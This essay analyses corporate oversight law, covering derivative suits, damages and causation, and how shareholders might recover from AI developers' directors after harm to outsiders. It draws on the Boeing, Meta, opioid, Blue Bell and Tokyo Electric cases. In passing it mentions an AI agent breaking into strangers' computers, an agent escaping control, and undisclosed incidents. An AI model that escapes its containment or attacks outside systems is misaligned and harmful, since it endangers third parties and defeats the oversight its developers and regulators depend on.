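Most well-known injury claims against AI developers concern people harmed while using a chatbot, not mass disasters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Florida has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

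The biggest payment to date came from a copyright case. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. American copyright law lets a court award damages within a set range for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much income they had lost. Victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would usually have to prove their losses individually, and a class action would be harder because their injuries would differ.

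A settlement gives shareholders a definite sum to claim, but companies usually settle without admitting wrongdoing, so shareholders then have to prove separately that the company broke the law and that the directors knowingly let it happen.

### Clean-up and legal costs

A court can also order a company to repair a public danger it created. California has asked for such an order against OpenAI, arguing that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a community shares. In an earlier public nuisance case in the state, a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

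For an AI developer, the equivalent would probably be new safeguards. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Shareholders could argue that such spending is a loss a careful board would have avoided. The directors could answer that the company would have had to pay for the safeguards anyway, so it lost only the extra cost of installing them late.

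Legal fees are the most likely of these losses. They begin as soon as someone sues or opens an investigation, and an American company normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins. But a company that wins has usually shown that it broke no law, so its shareholders have a weak oversight claim even though the fees are a real loss.

### Lost customers and licenses

Harm to outsiders reduces a company's sales only if customers learn of the harm, blame the company for it and can buy elsewhere. Blue Bell's customers had a strong reason to stop buying its ice cream because they were the people at risk. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers poses no such threat to the developer's customers. OpenAI said that the July attack had not affected customer data, its products' functions or the availability of its services, according to Xinhua. A business that depended on OpenAI's models might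 be alarmed and still renew its contract, especially if rival developers had experienced similar incidents.

Regulators can take away a company's market more abruptly. Arlen mentions closed plants, revoked licenses and exclusion from government work, any of which can reduce earnings for years. The United States has no general license to develop AI, so an American regulator cannot revoke one. The European Commission, however, can order a developer under the AI Act to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If a developer earned $5 billion a year in Europe, losing that market for a year could cost it far more than the maximum fine.

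Arlen describes how shareholders could recover such losses even when the dangerous conduct was itself legal. SolarWinds allegedly misled customers about how good its security was, and lying to customers is illegal. Arlen thinks SolarWinds shareholders would probably have won if they had sued over the directors' failure to oversee those statements. They would have had to show that customers' trust was central to the business, that the directors knowingly neglected their duty, and that the false statements led to the company's losses.

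Arlen expects the argument to also work for companies that lie about product safety. It would fit the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of its incidents. If a developer told customers that its agents were under control, and those customers left because an agent escaped, shareholders could blame the false assurance without showing that the escape itself broke a law. No court has adopted the theory. It would also exclude many losses, because customers who leave out of fear but never relied on a false statement may not count.

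### Dearer capital and insurance

After a disaster, lenders may demand higher interest, and insurers may raise premiums or refuse cover. If the developer in the example had to refinance $20 billion of debt at a rate half a percentage point higher, it would pay an extra $100 million a year. Kierans and colleagues describe research on nuclear power in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged operators by how well they managed risk, not just by whether they obeyed the rules. Operators that documented their safety work well could get insurance and financing more easily.

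Harm to outsiders may not raise an AI company's financing costs if investors still expect large profits. If lenders think every AI developer is equally risky, they charge all of them more, and a shareholder would struggle to show how much of the increase one board had caused.

Insurance that covers victims' claims moves part of the $6 billion from the company to the insurer. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Where insurers use them, more of the harm that victims can prove will become the company's own loss.

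A shareholder must avoid counting these costs twice, since a fall in the company's value may already reflect the fines and higher interest payments that investors expect.

### The suit against Alphabet's board

Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have begun to test these routes. Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit in a California federal court on November 11, 2026, against 13 of Alphabet's directors and executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen alleges that they let Google train its AI on pirated books, copied music and images, and people's voices while assuring investors that it developed AI responsibly (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

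The authors, artists and musicians have brought their own suits against Google. Rosen presents the cost of those suits as Alphabet's loss. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes Rosen's description of them as a "tidal wave of litigation". If Google paid the authors $1 billion, they would keep it, and Rosen would ask the directors to pay Alphabet the same amount.

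Rosen also claims a loss that does not depend on any author winning. Between April 2023 and November 2025, Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back its own shares. Rosen argues that the price was too high because investors did not know about the legal risk in Google's AI models. If the risk should have lowered the price by one percent, Alphabet overpaid by about $1.7 billion. Rosen would have to prove that investors did not know about the risk, which may be difficult because the authors' lawsuits were public.

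The suit seeks unspecified damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board oversees copyright and privacy compliance. Alphabet had not responded by the end of November. Google may still win some of the cases on which the claim depends, and its only losses from those would be legal fees and any business lost because of the dispute.

The Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System, a pension fund, is suing Alphabet's directors over privacy. It cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general over matters including illegal location tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). The fund still has to prove bad faith, but it can show a loss without predicting how other cases will end.

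### Laws that would protect developers

A legislature can close the main one of these routes by barring victims from suing. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do so for some "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, or the use of AI to develop a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would not be liable for these harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supports the bill.

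Oddly, the threshold means that a careless developer that caused $900 million of property damage could face claims for all of it, while one that caused $40 billion could face none.

The bill has stalled. On May 22, 2026, it went back to the Senate's Assignments committee under a rule for bills that miss a deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. Illinois enacted its audit and reporting law instead.

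Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish technical information from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. Because the bill is aimed at professional errors, it would do little for a developer whose agent attacked a stranger. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed three months later, would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law.

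The Price-Anderson Act has limited the nuclear industry's liability since 1957. Kierans and colleagues explain that the act caps what the industry must pay for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, and ensures that victims receive that money quickly. The cap does not reduce the damage an accident causes. SB 3444 would go further by removing a qualifying developer's liability for the harm instead of capping it.

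Such a shield would also reduce the damages available in a derivative suit, even though it would not mention directors or shareholders. If victims cannot sue the company, it pays them no judgments and has little reason to settle. Suppose that $5 billion of the $6 billion in the example would have gone to victims. With a shield, the most that shareholders could claim would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the share of the harm left out would rise from three quarters to seven eighths. Directors would have less to fear from an oversight claim, even though neither their conduct nor the harm to outsiders had changed.

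SB 3444's exception for recklessness might preserve some of the strongest claims. If directors knew a model was likely to cause a disaster and released it anyway, the same evidence could show their bad faith and the company's recklessness, so the shield would not apply. But a board can also act in bad faith by deliberately having no system for learning about danger. A court might find that those directors breached their duty but that the company was not reckless, because it never learned how dangerous its model was. The victims would then have no claim, and the shareholders could recover only losses the company had suffered in some other way.

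## What have shareholders recovered after disasters that hurt outsiders?

Even when a disaster has cost a company billions of dollars, its shareholders have recovered only a small fraction of that loss from the directors. Nearly all the money has come from settlements, because until 2026 no oversight suit in Delaware had gone through a full trial. A Japanese court ordered executives to pay most of the cost of a catastrophe, but a higher court reversed the order three years later.

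### Boeing, twice

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation to resolve a criminal charge over its dealings with the federal aviation regulator (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Most of the compensation went to airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The long grounding of the fleet cost much more, and Boeing put its total costs from the crashes above $20 billion.

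Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, allowed a shareholder suit over Boeing's crashes to proceed in September 2021. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes and did not regularly discuss the subject. Two months after the ruling, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The payment covered about one percent of Boeing's costs. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to have different people serve as chief executive and chair.

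On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The regulator grounded 171 planes and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement, and in 2025 Boeing promised another $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

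Three public pension funds sued 25 directors and officers. They spent 95 pages of their complaint on reports the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft and faulty records. The funds argued that nearly all of these were red flags. They also wanted the defendants to return bonuses tied to production targets.

Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She found that many of the reports concerned ordinary business risk, such as the difficulty of hiring after the pandemic. Some mentioned letters from the regulator without telling the directors what the letters were about, and others described problems unrelated to the missing bolts. Zurn called the rest "yellow flags", and the claim for the bonuses failed along with the oversight claim. The funds also compared Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had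 allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money, but they could not point to any law that Boeing's production targets broke.

The reforms from the earlier settlement helped the directors win. The board now discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Zurn was wary of treating this reporting as evidence of disloyalty, because the law requires it of a board. Jim Beha, a lawyer who advises companies, said in Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) that directors who do their jobs need not worry about such claims.

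Boeing employees had been wrongly certifying production steps as complete, and directors learned from a 2023 report that two years of work on the problem had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". In the ruling, Zurn accepted this as a risk that management was still trying to reduce. Under that approach, the directors of an AI developer could hear for years that its safeguards were failing without being liable, as long as managers kept presenting credible plans to fix them.

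### Meta and the price of a privacy scandal

In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook, now Meta, had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 to stop sharing users' personal data without their consent. The scandal led to a $5.1 billion penalty, a $725 million settlement with users and large fines in Europe, according to Fortune (2025). Shareholders wanted Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders to reimburse Meta for the penalty and other legal costs, which the shareholders estimated at more than $8 billion in total.

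The regulator's penalty gave the shareholders a definite figure for what the scandal had cost Meta, so they did not have to put a value on the harm to people whose profiles were leaked, which is hard to do. They also alleged that the directors had used investors' money to protect Zuckerberg. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) described this as an accusation that the directors got themselves out of trouble by having the company pay the fine.

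The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the parties announced a settlement at the start of the second day. Zuckerberg was due to testify within days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Jason Kint, who heads a trade group for online publishers, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the deal was "a missed opportunity for public accountability." The sum turned out to be $190 million, about 2.4 percent of what the shareholders had sought. The Court of Chancery approved it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

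The risk of losing explains the low $190 million settlement better than the defendants' wealth does, since Zuckerberg alone could have paid the full $8 billion. The shareholders had to prove that Meta's leaders knowingly let it break its agreement with the regulator, and that this caused the losses. If only the odds had mattered, accepting $190 million would have made sense for shareholders who saw a 2.4 percent chance of winning the full $8 billion. They probably thought their chances were higher, since plaintiffs also accept less to avoid years of appeals.

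In October 2026, Meta lost a $25 billion data-privacy judgment to the state of New Mexico, according to headlines collected on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. That is about three times what Meta's shareholders had sought over Cambridge Analytica.

### Four opioid settlements

The harm in lawsuits over opioid painkillers is closer to what AI might cause, because it had many victims and many companies and people contributed to it. American law requires companies that distribute addictive drugs to watch for and report suspicious orders. Shareholders accused the boards of Walmart and three wholesalers (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) of letting their companies neglect this duty while hundreds of thousands of people died of overdoses.

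Part of that harm became a corporate loss when companies settled with states and local governments. In 2021 the three wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. In 2022 Walmart, which runs thousands of pharmacies, agreed to pay $3.1 billion.

The shareholder suits then produced, or had already produced, much smaller sums for the companies:

- McKesson received $175 million in a settlement reached before the $21 billion deal.
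- Cardinal Health received $124 million in 2022.
- Walmart received $123 million under a settlement announced in 2024.
- AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, received $111 million, a figure that Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) confirms.

The total is $533 million, or about 2.2 percent of what the four companies agreed to pay in those two deals. The cases did not all proceed under the same rules. Cardinal Health is an Ohio company, and its suit was in federal court there. The McKesson suit was in federal court in California, and the other two were in the Court of Chancery.

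McKesson's shareholders gave up their claim before anyone knew the company's final bill. If shareholders wait for the final figure, the directors may argue that the suit came too late. Shareholders could face the same choice after an AI disaster if victims' claims took a decade to resolve.

The AmerisourceBergen case also showed how a victims' lawsuit can affect a shareholders' suit. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia ruled for the wholesalers against a city and county that blamed them for the local epidemic, finding that they had kept adequate controls on suspicious orders. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the shareholders' suit because of that finding, though he thought their allegations would otherwise have been strong enough to proceed. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2023, holding that one judge's view of disputed facts did not settle them for shareholders who had taken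 no part in the earlier case.

### Blue Bell goes to trial

Blue Bell is a much smaller company than the others, and its case has gone furthest. The listeria outbreak killed three people and forced the company to recall everything it sold. Its main cost was the months without sales. In 2020 Blue Bell pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food and agreed to pay $19.35 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its former chief executive, Paul Kruse, later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine.

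Investors recovered $60 million when a related suit settled in 2020. This was probably the suit that Insurance Journal (2018) described, in which Judge Joseph Slights found it "reasonably conceivable" that Blue Bell officials had not used their "best efforts" to keep the plants clean. If so, the settlement is weak evidence of what an oversight claim is worth, because an oversight claim requires proof of bad faith, which is much harder to prove than a failure to use best efforts.

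After the Delaware Supreme Court revived Jack Marchand's oversight suit in 2019, Blue Bell's board set up a special committee to investigate. The committee decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, which made Blue Bell a plaintiff against its own leaders. Marchand died in 2022, and in 2024 the committee handed the case back to his estate. Blue Bell then argued that the $60 million settlement had ended this case as well. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected that argument in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025), Blue Bell had said nothing about the settlement's effect on the case for more than five years.

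#### The evidence

The trial began on February 24, 2026, and testimony ended on March 25. Much of Cook's questioning concerned the US Army, an important customer that had complained about sanitation in Blue Bell's plants. Andy Kollman, the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, testified that he began testing finished products after the Army complained. In 2011 the tests found possible listeria. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Kollman said the chief executive then stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale.

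Kruse described a company that took safety seriously. He testified that its leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, that staff and production meetings took place twice a week, and that the board met every month and kept detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because managers may have talked about sanitation constantly while the directors never heard about the positive tests, which is the failure the Supreme Court described in 2019.

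At closing arguments on July 28, Cook asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" that left managers to decide what to report could count as a food safety reporting system. James Yoch, a lawyer for the directors and officers, answered that some food safety information had reached the board, although perhaps not the Army's concerns. He added that even a complete failure of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they knew they were neglecting their duty.

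If Cook accepts Yoch's last point, he can rule for the directors without deciding what the outbreak cost the company or whether a better board would have prevented it. If he rules against them, he will probably have to decide both, and he would be the first Delaware judge to do so after a full oversight trial. Bloomberg Law wrote in April that the directors were very likely to win. It reported in August that Cook might rule later in the year, but he appears not to have ruled by mid-November.

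#### Why this case did not settle

A lack of insurance may help explain why Blue Bell's leaders went to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) observed that insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims at many other companies, but Blue Bell's directors and officers had no such cover. The company had tried to make other insurers pay to defend the suit. A federal judge in Texas ruled against it in 2022, reasoning, according to Food Safety News (2022), that leaders who had knowingly breached their duties were not "insured" under the policy. The judge was interpreting an insurance contract, years before Cook heard any witness, so his ruling does not settle what the directors knew.

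Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance policies also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court's final ruling that it occurred. A shareholder who proves bad faith at trial may therefore eliminate the coverage that would have paid the judgment. A settlement avoids this because no judge decides what the directors knew. When there is insurance, both sides have a strong reason to settle before a ruling, which is one reason so few rulings on damages exist.

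### Tokyo Electric Power and the largest award

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Shareholders of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, sued on the company's behalf for 22 trillion yen. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, then worth roughly $97 billion.

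The award was so large because Japanese law had made the harm to outsiders the company's own debt. A 1961 statute imposes strict liability for nuclear damage on a plant's operator, with no upper limit. The court counted three costs:

| Cost to Tokyo Electric Power | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | 7.1 |
| Removing and storing contaminated soil and waste | 4.6 |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 1.6 |

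Damage outside the plant accounted for the top two rows, nearly nine tenths of the total.

The shareholders also did not have to prove bad faith, because Japanese law makes directors liable to their company for carelessness. In 2002 a government research body had warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike off Fukushima. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power's engineers used that warning to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 meters at the site, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. An executive, Sakae Muto, asked for more study instead of ordering protective work. The district court found that making the main buildings watertight could probably have prevented the disaster. It did not hold a fifth executive liable, because he had joined the board too late for the work to be finished in time.

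#### The reversal

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court threw out the whole award because it found that the executives had not had enough warning. In its view, avoiding the danger would have meant shutting the plant down while the work was done, and the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to require such a drastic step. The court did not find that the accident had cost the company less, but without a breach of duty the executives were not liable for any of the loss.

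The shareholders' side said it would appeal to Japan's Supreme Court, but that court's earlier Fukushima decisions are not encouraging. In March 2025 it upheld the criminal acquittals of Muto and another former executive. In 2022 it refused to hold the government liable, reasoning that a seawall built to withstand the predicted wave would probably not have stopped the much larger real one. The shareholders can reply that the district court relied on watertight buildings as well as seawalls, but they would have to show that the watertight buildings would have worked against the larger wave.

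The Tokyo Electric Power case is probably the best guide to how a derivative suit would work if a law made AI developers pay for all the harm they cause. Nearly all the harm from a catastrophe would then count as the company's loss, and shareholders could sue the directors over it. They would still have to show that the directors had enough warning to act, and warnings about a disaster that has never happened tend to be disputed forecasts. A board choosing between withdrawing its main product and waiting for better evidence is in much the same position as Tokyo Electric Power's executives were in 2008.

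### The recoveries side by side

The table puts these cases together. "Unspecified" means that the shareholders sued for damages without a widely reported total.

| Harm to outsiders | The company's own loss | Sum sought or awarded | Sum recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing crashes: 346 deaths | More than $20 billion | Unspecified | $237.5 million |
| Boeing door plug: 8 minor injuries | Grounded planes, a production cap, compensation to airlines | Unspecified | Nothing (dismissed in 2026) |
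| Meta: data of up to 87 million users | More than $8 billion, by the shareholders' estimate | More than $8 billion sought | $190 million |
| McKesson: opioid addiction and deaths | Part of a $21 billion settlement by three wholesalers | Unspecified | $175 million |
| Cardinal Health: opioid addiction and deaths | Part of the same $21 billion | Unspecified | $124 million |
| AmerisourceBergen: opioid addiction and deaths | Part of the same $21 billion | Unspecified | $111 million |
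| Walmart: opioid addiction and deaths | $3.1 billion | Unspecified | $123 million |
| Blue Bell: 3 deaths | $19.35 million in penalties, plus a full recall and lost sales | Unspecified | $60 million in a related suit; ruling awaited in the oversight suit |
| Tokyo Electric Power: more than 150,000 people displaced | At least 13.3 trillion yen | 22 trillion yen sought, 13.3 trillion awarded | Nothing (reversed in 2025) |

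The American settlements with large companies are similar in size, even though the companies' losses were not. Walmart lost about $3 billion and Boeing more than $20 billion, yet Boeing's recovery was less than twice Walmart's. If settlements were proportional to the company's loss, Boeing's should have been six or seven times as large. The most likely explanation is insurance limits. A large company may carry a few hundred million dollars of insurance for its directors, and few directors could add much of their own money. Plaintiffs therefore have little to gain from proving a loss of $20 billion instead of $3 billion.

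For the same reason, a settlement is not a reliable estimate of how much loss the directors caused. A payment of $124 million may come from a strong case with little insurance or a weak case with a lot. The amounts also leave out changes to how a company is run. At Boeing, those changes may have mattered more than the cash to the people who fly in its planes, although they did not prevent the door plug blowout.

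The table lists some of the best-known and most successful suits. It leaves out most of the claims that courts dismissed, including those against the directors of SolarWinds and Citigroup, and many shareholders never sue because their lawyers expect dismissal. Its average would greatly overstate what shareholders can expect to recover after a disaster. The directors of an AI developer would be more likely to face a claim like the one over the door plug, which ended before any witness testified, than one that recovered nine figures.

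## What must be proved about causation, and by whom?

A shareholder who proves that the directors acted in bad faith and that the company lost money can win damages only if the bad faith caused the loss. Delaware has not settled who must prove causation, largely because almost every oversight suit has ended in dismissal or settlement before a judge needed to decide.

The doubt goes back to *Caremark*, where Allen wrote that the shareholders would have to show that the directors knew or should have known of lawbreaking, that they took no good-faith steps to stop it, and that this failure "proximately resulted in the losses complained of". (A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.) He added that, because of a then-recent Delaware Supreme Court decision, *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor*, causation might instead be "an affirmative defense".

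Whether causation is treated as an element of the claim or as an affirmative defense determines who loses when the evidence is missing. A plaintiff has to prove every element of a claim, so if causation is an element, the directors win. Defendants have to prove an affirmative defense, so if causation is treated as one, missing evidence would count against them. Evidence about causation is often missing in oversight cases because the plaintiff alleges that the board did nothing, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had acted.

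Allen had good reason to be careful, since the Supreme Court had reversed him in *Cede*. Technicolor, a film-processing company, had agreed in 1982 to sell itself for $23 a share. Cinerama, a shareholder, sued the directors for approving the sale without informing themselves properly. Allen assumed that the directors had been careless but ruled for them anyway. As he later recounted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Cinerama, Inc. v. Technicolor, Inc.* (1994), the sale price was far above the market price, and nothing at trial had persuaded him that anyone else would have paid more. He concluded that Cinerama had not shown any injury.

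In 1993 the Delaware Supreme Court held that Cinerama did not need to show an injury to shift the burden of proof to Technicolor's directors. Once a shareholder proves that directors approved a sale without informing themselves, the directors must prove that the sale was entirely fair. Technicolor's directors did so when the case returned to Chancellor Allen, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in their favor in 1995.

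That ruling is hard to apply to oversight. A judge can examine a sale's price and the negotiations behind it, but an oversight case usually involves no transaction. If the burden does shift, the directors would presumably have to prove that the company would have suffered the same loss even if they had done their job.

### A tort or a breach of loyalty?

McCormick (2022), in *City of Detroit Police and Fire Retirement System v. Joseph Hamrock*, described two possible answers without choosing between them. An oversight claim might work like an ordinary tort claim, such as one against a careless driver, in which the plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach, causation and damages. Or it might follow the stricter rules for people entrusted with someone else's affairs, in which case the shareholder would prove the breach and the directors would have to justify themselves. McCormick noted that no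 oversight case had yet gone to trial. Two have since, but the Meta case settled on the second day of trial, and the judge in the 2026 Blue Bell trial appears not to have ruled yet.

Shapira argues for the loyalty approach. Since *Stone*, an oversight failure has been a breach of the duty of loyalty, and in Shapira's account a shareholder alleging disloyalty has to prove only the duty and the breach before the burden shifts to the directors. If the shareholder wants directors to hand back bonuses they earned while the company was breaking the law, causation does not matter. If the shareholder wants damages, Shapira accepts that causation must be shown, but expects judges to resolve uncertainty about causation and the amount of damages against the directors. Otherwise disloyal directors could escape paying, which would be unfair and weaken deterrence.

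Given that concession, both approaches require a shareholder seeking damages to have some evidence that the board's failure led to the loss. They differ over what a judge should do when that evidence is inconclusive.

#### The case for making shareholders prove it

The tort approach naturally starts with Allen's list, and Delaware judges still use versions of it. In *Rojas v. Ellison* (2019), Chancellor Bouchard of the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted a three-part test for ignoring red flags, the last part of which is that the failure "resulted in damage to the corporation". But Allen's list is weaker support than it appears, because he was describing a breach of the duty of care, ten years before *Stone* moved oversight to the duty of loyalty, and he qualified the causation requirement in the same sentence.

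A better argument is that damages are meant to replace what the defendant's wrong took away. A board can neglect its duty in bad faith without causing any harm, for instance if the disaster came from a defect that no inspection would have found. Making the directors pay for that disaster would punish them rather than compensate the company. The sums are also very large. Boeing's directors could have owed more than $20 billion on evenly balanced evidence if they had been required to disprove causation.

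*A Theory of Corporate Remedies* (2026) proposes that in cases involving public companies, courts should prefer injunctions, then the return of private gains, and only then compensation. A shareholder who proves a breach but no financial loss would receive nominal damages, a token sum that records the wrong. Judges could then keep a demanding standard of proof for compensation without declaring that the directors had done nothing wrong. The proposal would also apply that standard to the return of gains, for which Shapira would require no proof of causation.

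Nominal damages would do little for a company that has just paid a billion-dollar fine, and they would give lawyers little reason to bring a case. The loyalty approach makes the most sense when the directors' own neglect has destroyed evidence or kept it from being created. A board that never asked about safety leaves no minutes showing what it would have done with the answer, so requiring the shareholder to prove this lets the directors benefit from their neglect.

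A judge could also require the shareholder to prove that the board's failure caused some loss, and then resolve doubts about the amount against the directors. That would be consistent with Shapira's concession and still protect directors whose neglect caused no loss.

#### Does the shareholder need to show damage at the start?

Shapira criticizes the *Rojas* court for considering damage too early in the case. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, had paid $50 million to settle a customer lawsuit over allegedly false discounts. Less than three months after a judge approved the settlement, the Los Angeles City Attorney also sued the chain over its advertised prices. A shareholder, Rojas, then sued the directors for ignoring the problem.

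At that point the court only had to decide whether the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Shapira argues that this likelihood does not depend on how much they would eventually pay, and that requiring proof of damage at this stage leads to premature dismissals.

His criticism applies more to the test Bouchard quoted than to Bouchard's reason for dismissing the suit. J.C. Penney had not admitted liability in the settlement and had promised to follow the pricing laws from then on. Bouchard found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the directors knew of any continuing violation, so Rojas's suit would have failed even if the test had not mentioned damage.

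The test also has some merit, because directors who will probably never owe more than a token sum have less reason to block a lawsuit than directors facing ruin. But this point will decide few disputes about early dismissal, because a company whose shareholders bring an oversight suit has usually already paid a large and well-publicized bill.

### What counts as a cause

Judges must also decide which test of causation to use. The usual test is but-for causation, which is met if the loss would not have occurred without the breach. The less demanding alternative is met if the breach was a substantial factor in the loss.

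Suppose a board ignores reports of a faulty safety valve at a chemical plant. On the day the valve fails, an engineer makes a separate mistake that would have blown up the plant on its own. The board's failure did not cause the explosion under the but-for test, since the plant would have exploded anyway, but it might have under the substantial-factor test.

Shapira finds little guidance on which causation test applies. One could argue that shareholders who want compensation must meet the normal but-for test. One could also argue that the substantial-factor test is enough, as it is for intentional torts, because oversight liability also depends on a state of mind, namely bad faith. That comparison is imperfect because someone who commits a battery means to make contact with the victim, while directors who ignore their duties usually hope that nothing will go wrong.

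### The warning must resemble the disaster

Judges already require one kind of causal link before an oversight suit can proceed. When shareholders accuse directors of ignoring a red flag, the warning must be similar enough to the later disaster. McCormick applied this requirement in *Hamrock*, a case about a series of gas explosions in Massachusetts.

In September 2018 a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource was replacing a century-old cast-iron gas main in Lawrence, Massachusetts. Lines attached to the old main relayed its pressure to a regulator, the device that controlled the flow of gas. The crew disconnected the old main without first moving those lines to the new one. As pressure in the old main fell, the regulator let high-pressure gas into a system built for low pressure. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, injured 22 and damaged 131 buildings. According to Fire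 Law Blog, NiSource paid $53 million in federal fines and settled with the state for $56 million.

Detroit's police and fire pension fund sued the directors, blaming the disaster on bad record-keeping. The subsidiary had no drawings of the pressure lines at most of its stations, though federal rules required gas companies to give their workers access to accurate construction records. The fund argued that the board knew of several violations. McCormick considered each warning separately.

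| Warning | Had it reached the board before the explosions? | Resemblance to the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations in 2016 listing poor records as a risk | Yes | Too general |
| A 2015 explosion in Ohio involving an abandoned pipe missing from company records | Yes | Same set of rules, but a different fault at a different subsidiary |
| 261 violations in Indiana, over buried equipment that staff failed to locate in time and inaccurate maps | Yes | Closer, but still a different subsidiary and state |
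| A 2015 staff notice that a broken pressure line could cause a "catastrophic event" | The fund had no specific facts showing this | Very close |
| A 2016 episode of excess pressure in Taunton, Massachusetts | The fund had no specific facts showing this | Same subsidiary and same type of event |

The fund lost because the warnings it could trace to the board were not similar enough to the disaster, and it could not show that the most similar ones had reached the board. Federal prosecutors had used the 2015 notice as evidence that the subsidiary knew of the danger, but what the subsidiary's staff knew did not count as the board's knowledge. McCormick accepted that the directors had probably learned of the notice from the prosecutors' filing in 2020, which was too late.

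McCormick asked whether the known warnings would have alerted a reasonable observer to the risk of the explosions. "General risks are not 'red flags' of a specific corporate trauma," she wrote, and a board that hears about general risks may simply have a reporting system that works. She found the Indiana violations the hardest to dismiss. If employees in Indiana could not find buried equipment, employees elsewhere might not either. But she thought it too great a leap to infer from this a risk of pressure failure in another state. She relied on an earlier case against Dow Chemical's directors, in which a past bribery fine had not put the board on notice of alleged bribery by different managers in another country.

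The Court of Chancery reasoned similarly in a 2024 case against Walgreens's directors. The pharmacy chain had dispensed and billed for more insulin pens than some patients were prescribed, and settled with the government for $209.2 million. The shareholders cited other legal violations at the company as red flags. The judge answered that knowing of "illegality in one corner of a vast business" does not alert directors to a distinct problem elsewhere (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, *2024 Caremark Developments*).

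Vice Chancellor Glasscock has described this requirement as one of proximate cause. It also serves as evidence of bad faith, since directors can hardly have ignored a danger that nobody pointed out to them. Evidence of bad faith may not prove causation, though, because a warning can describe the coming disaster exactly and still arrive too late for anyone to prevent it. The Tokyo District Court excused one of Tokyo Electric Power's executives for a similar reason.

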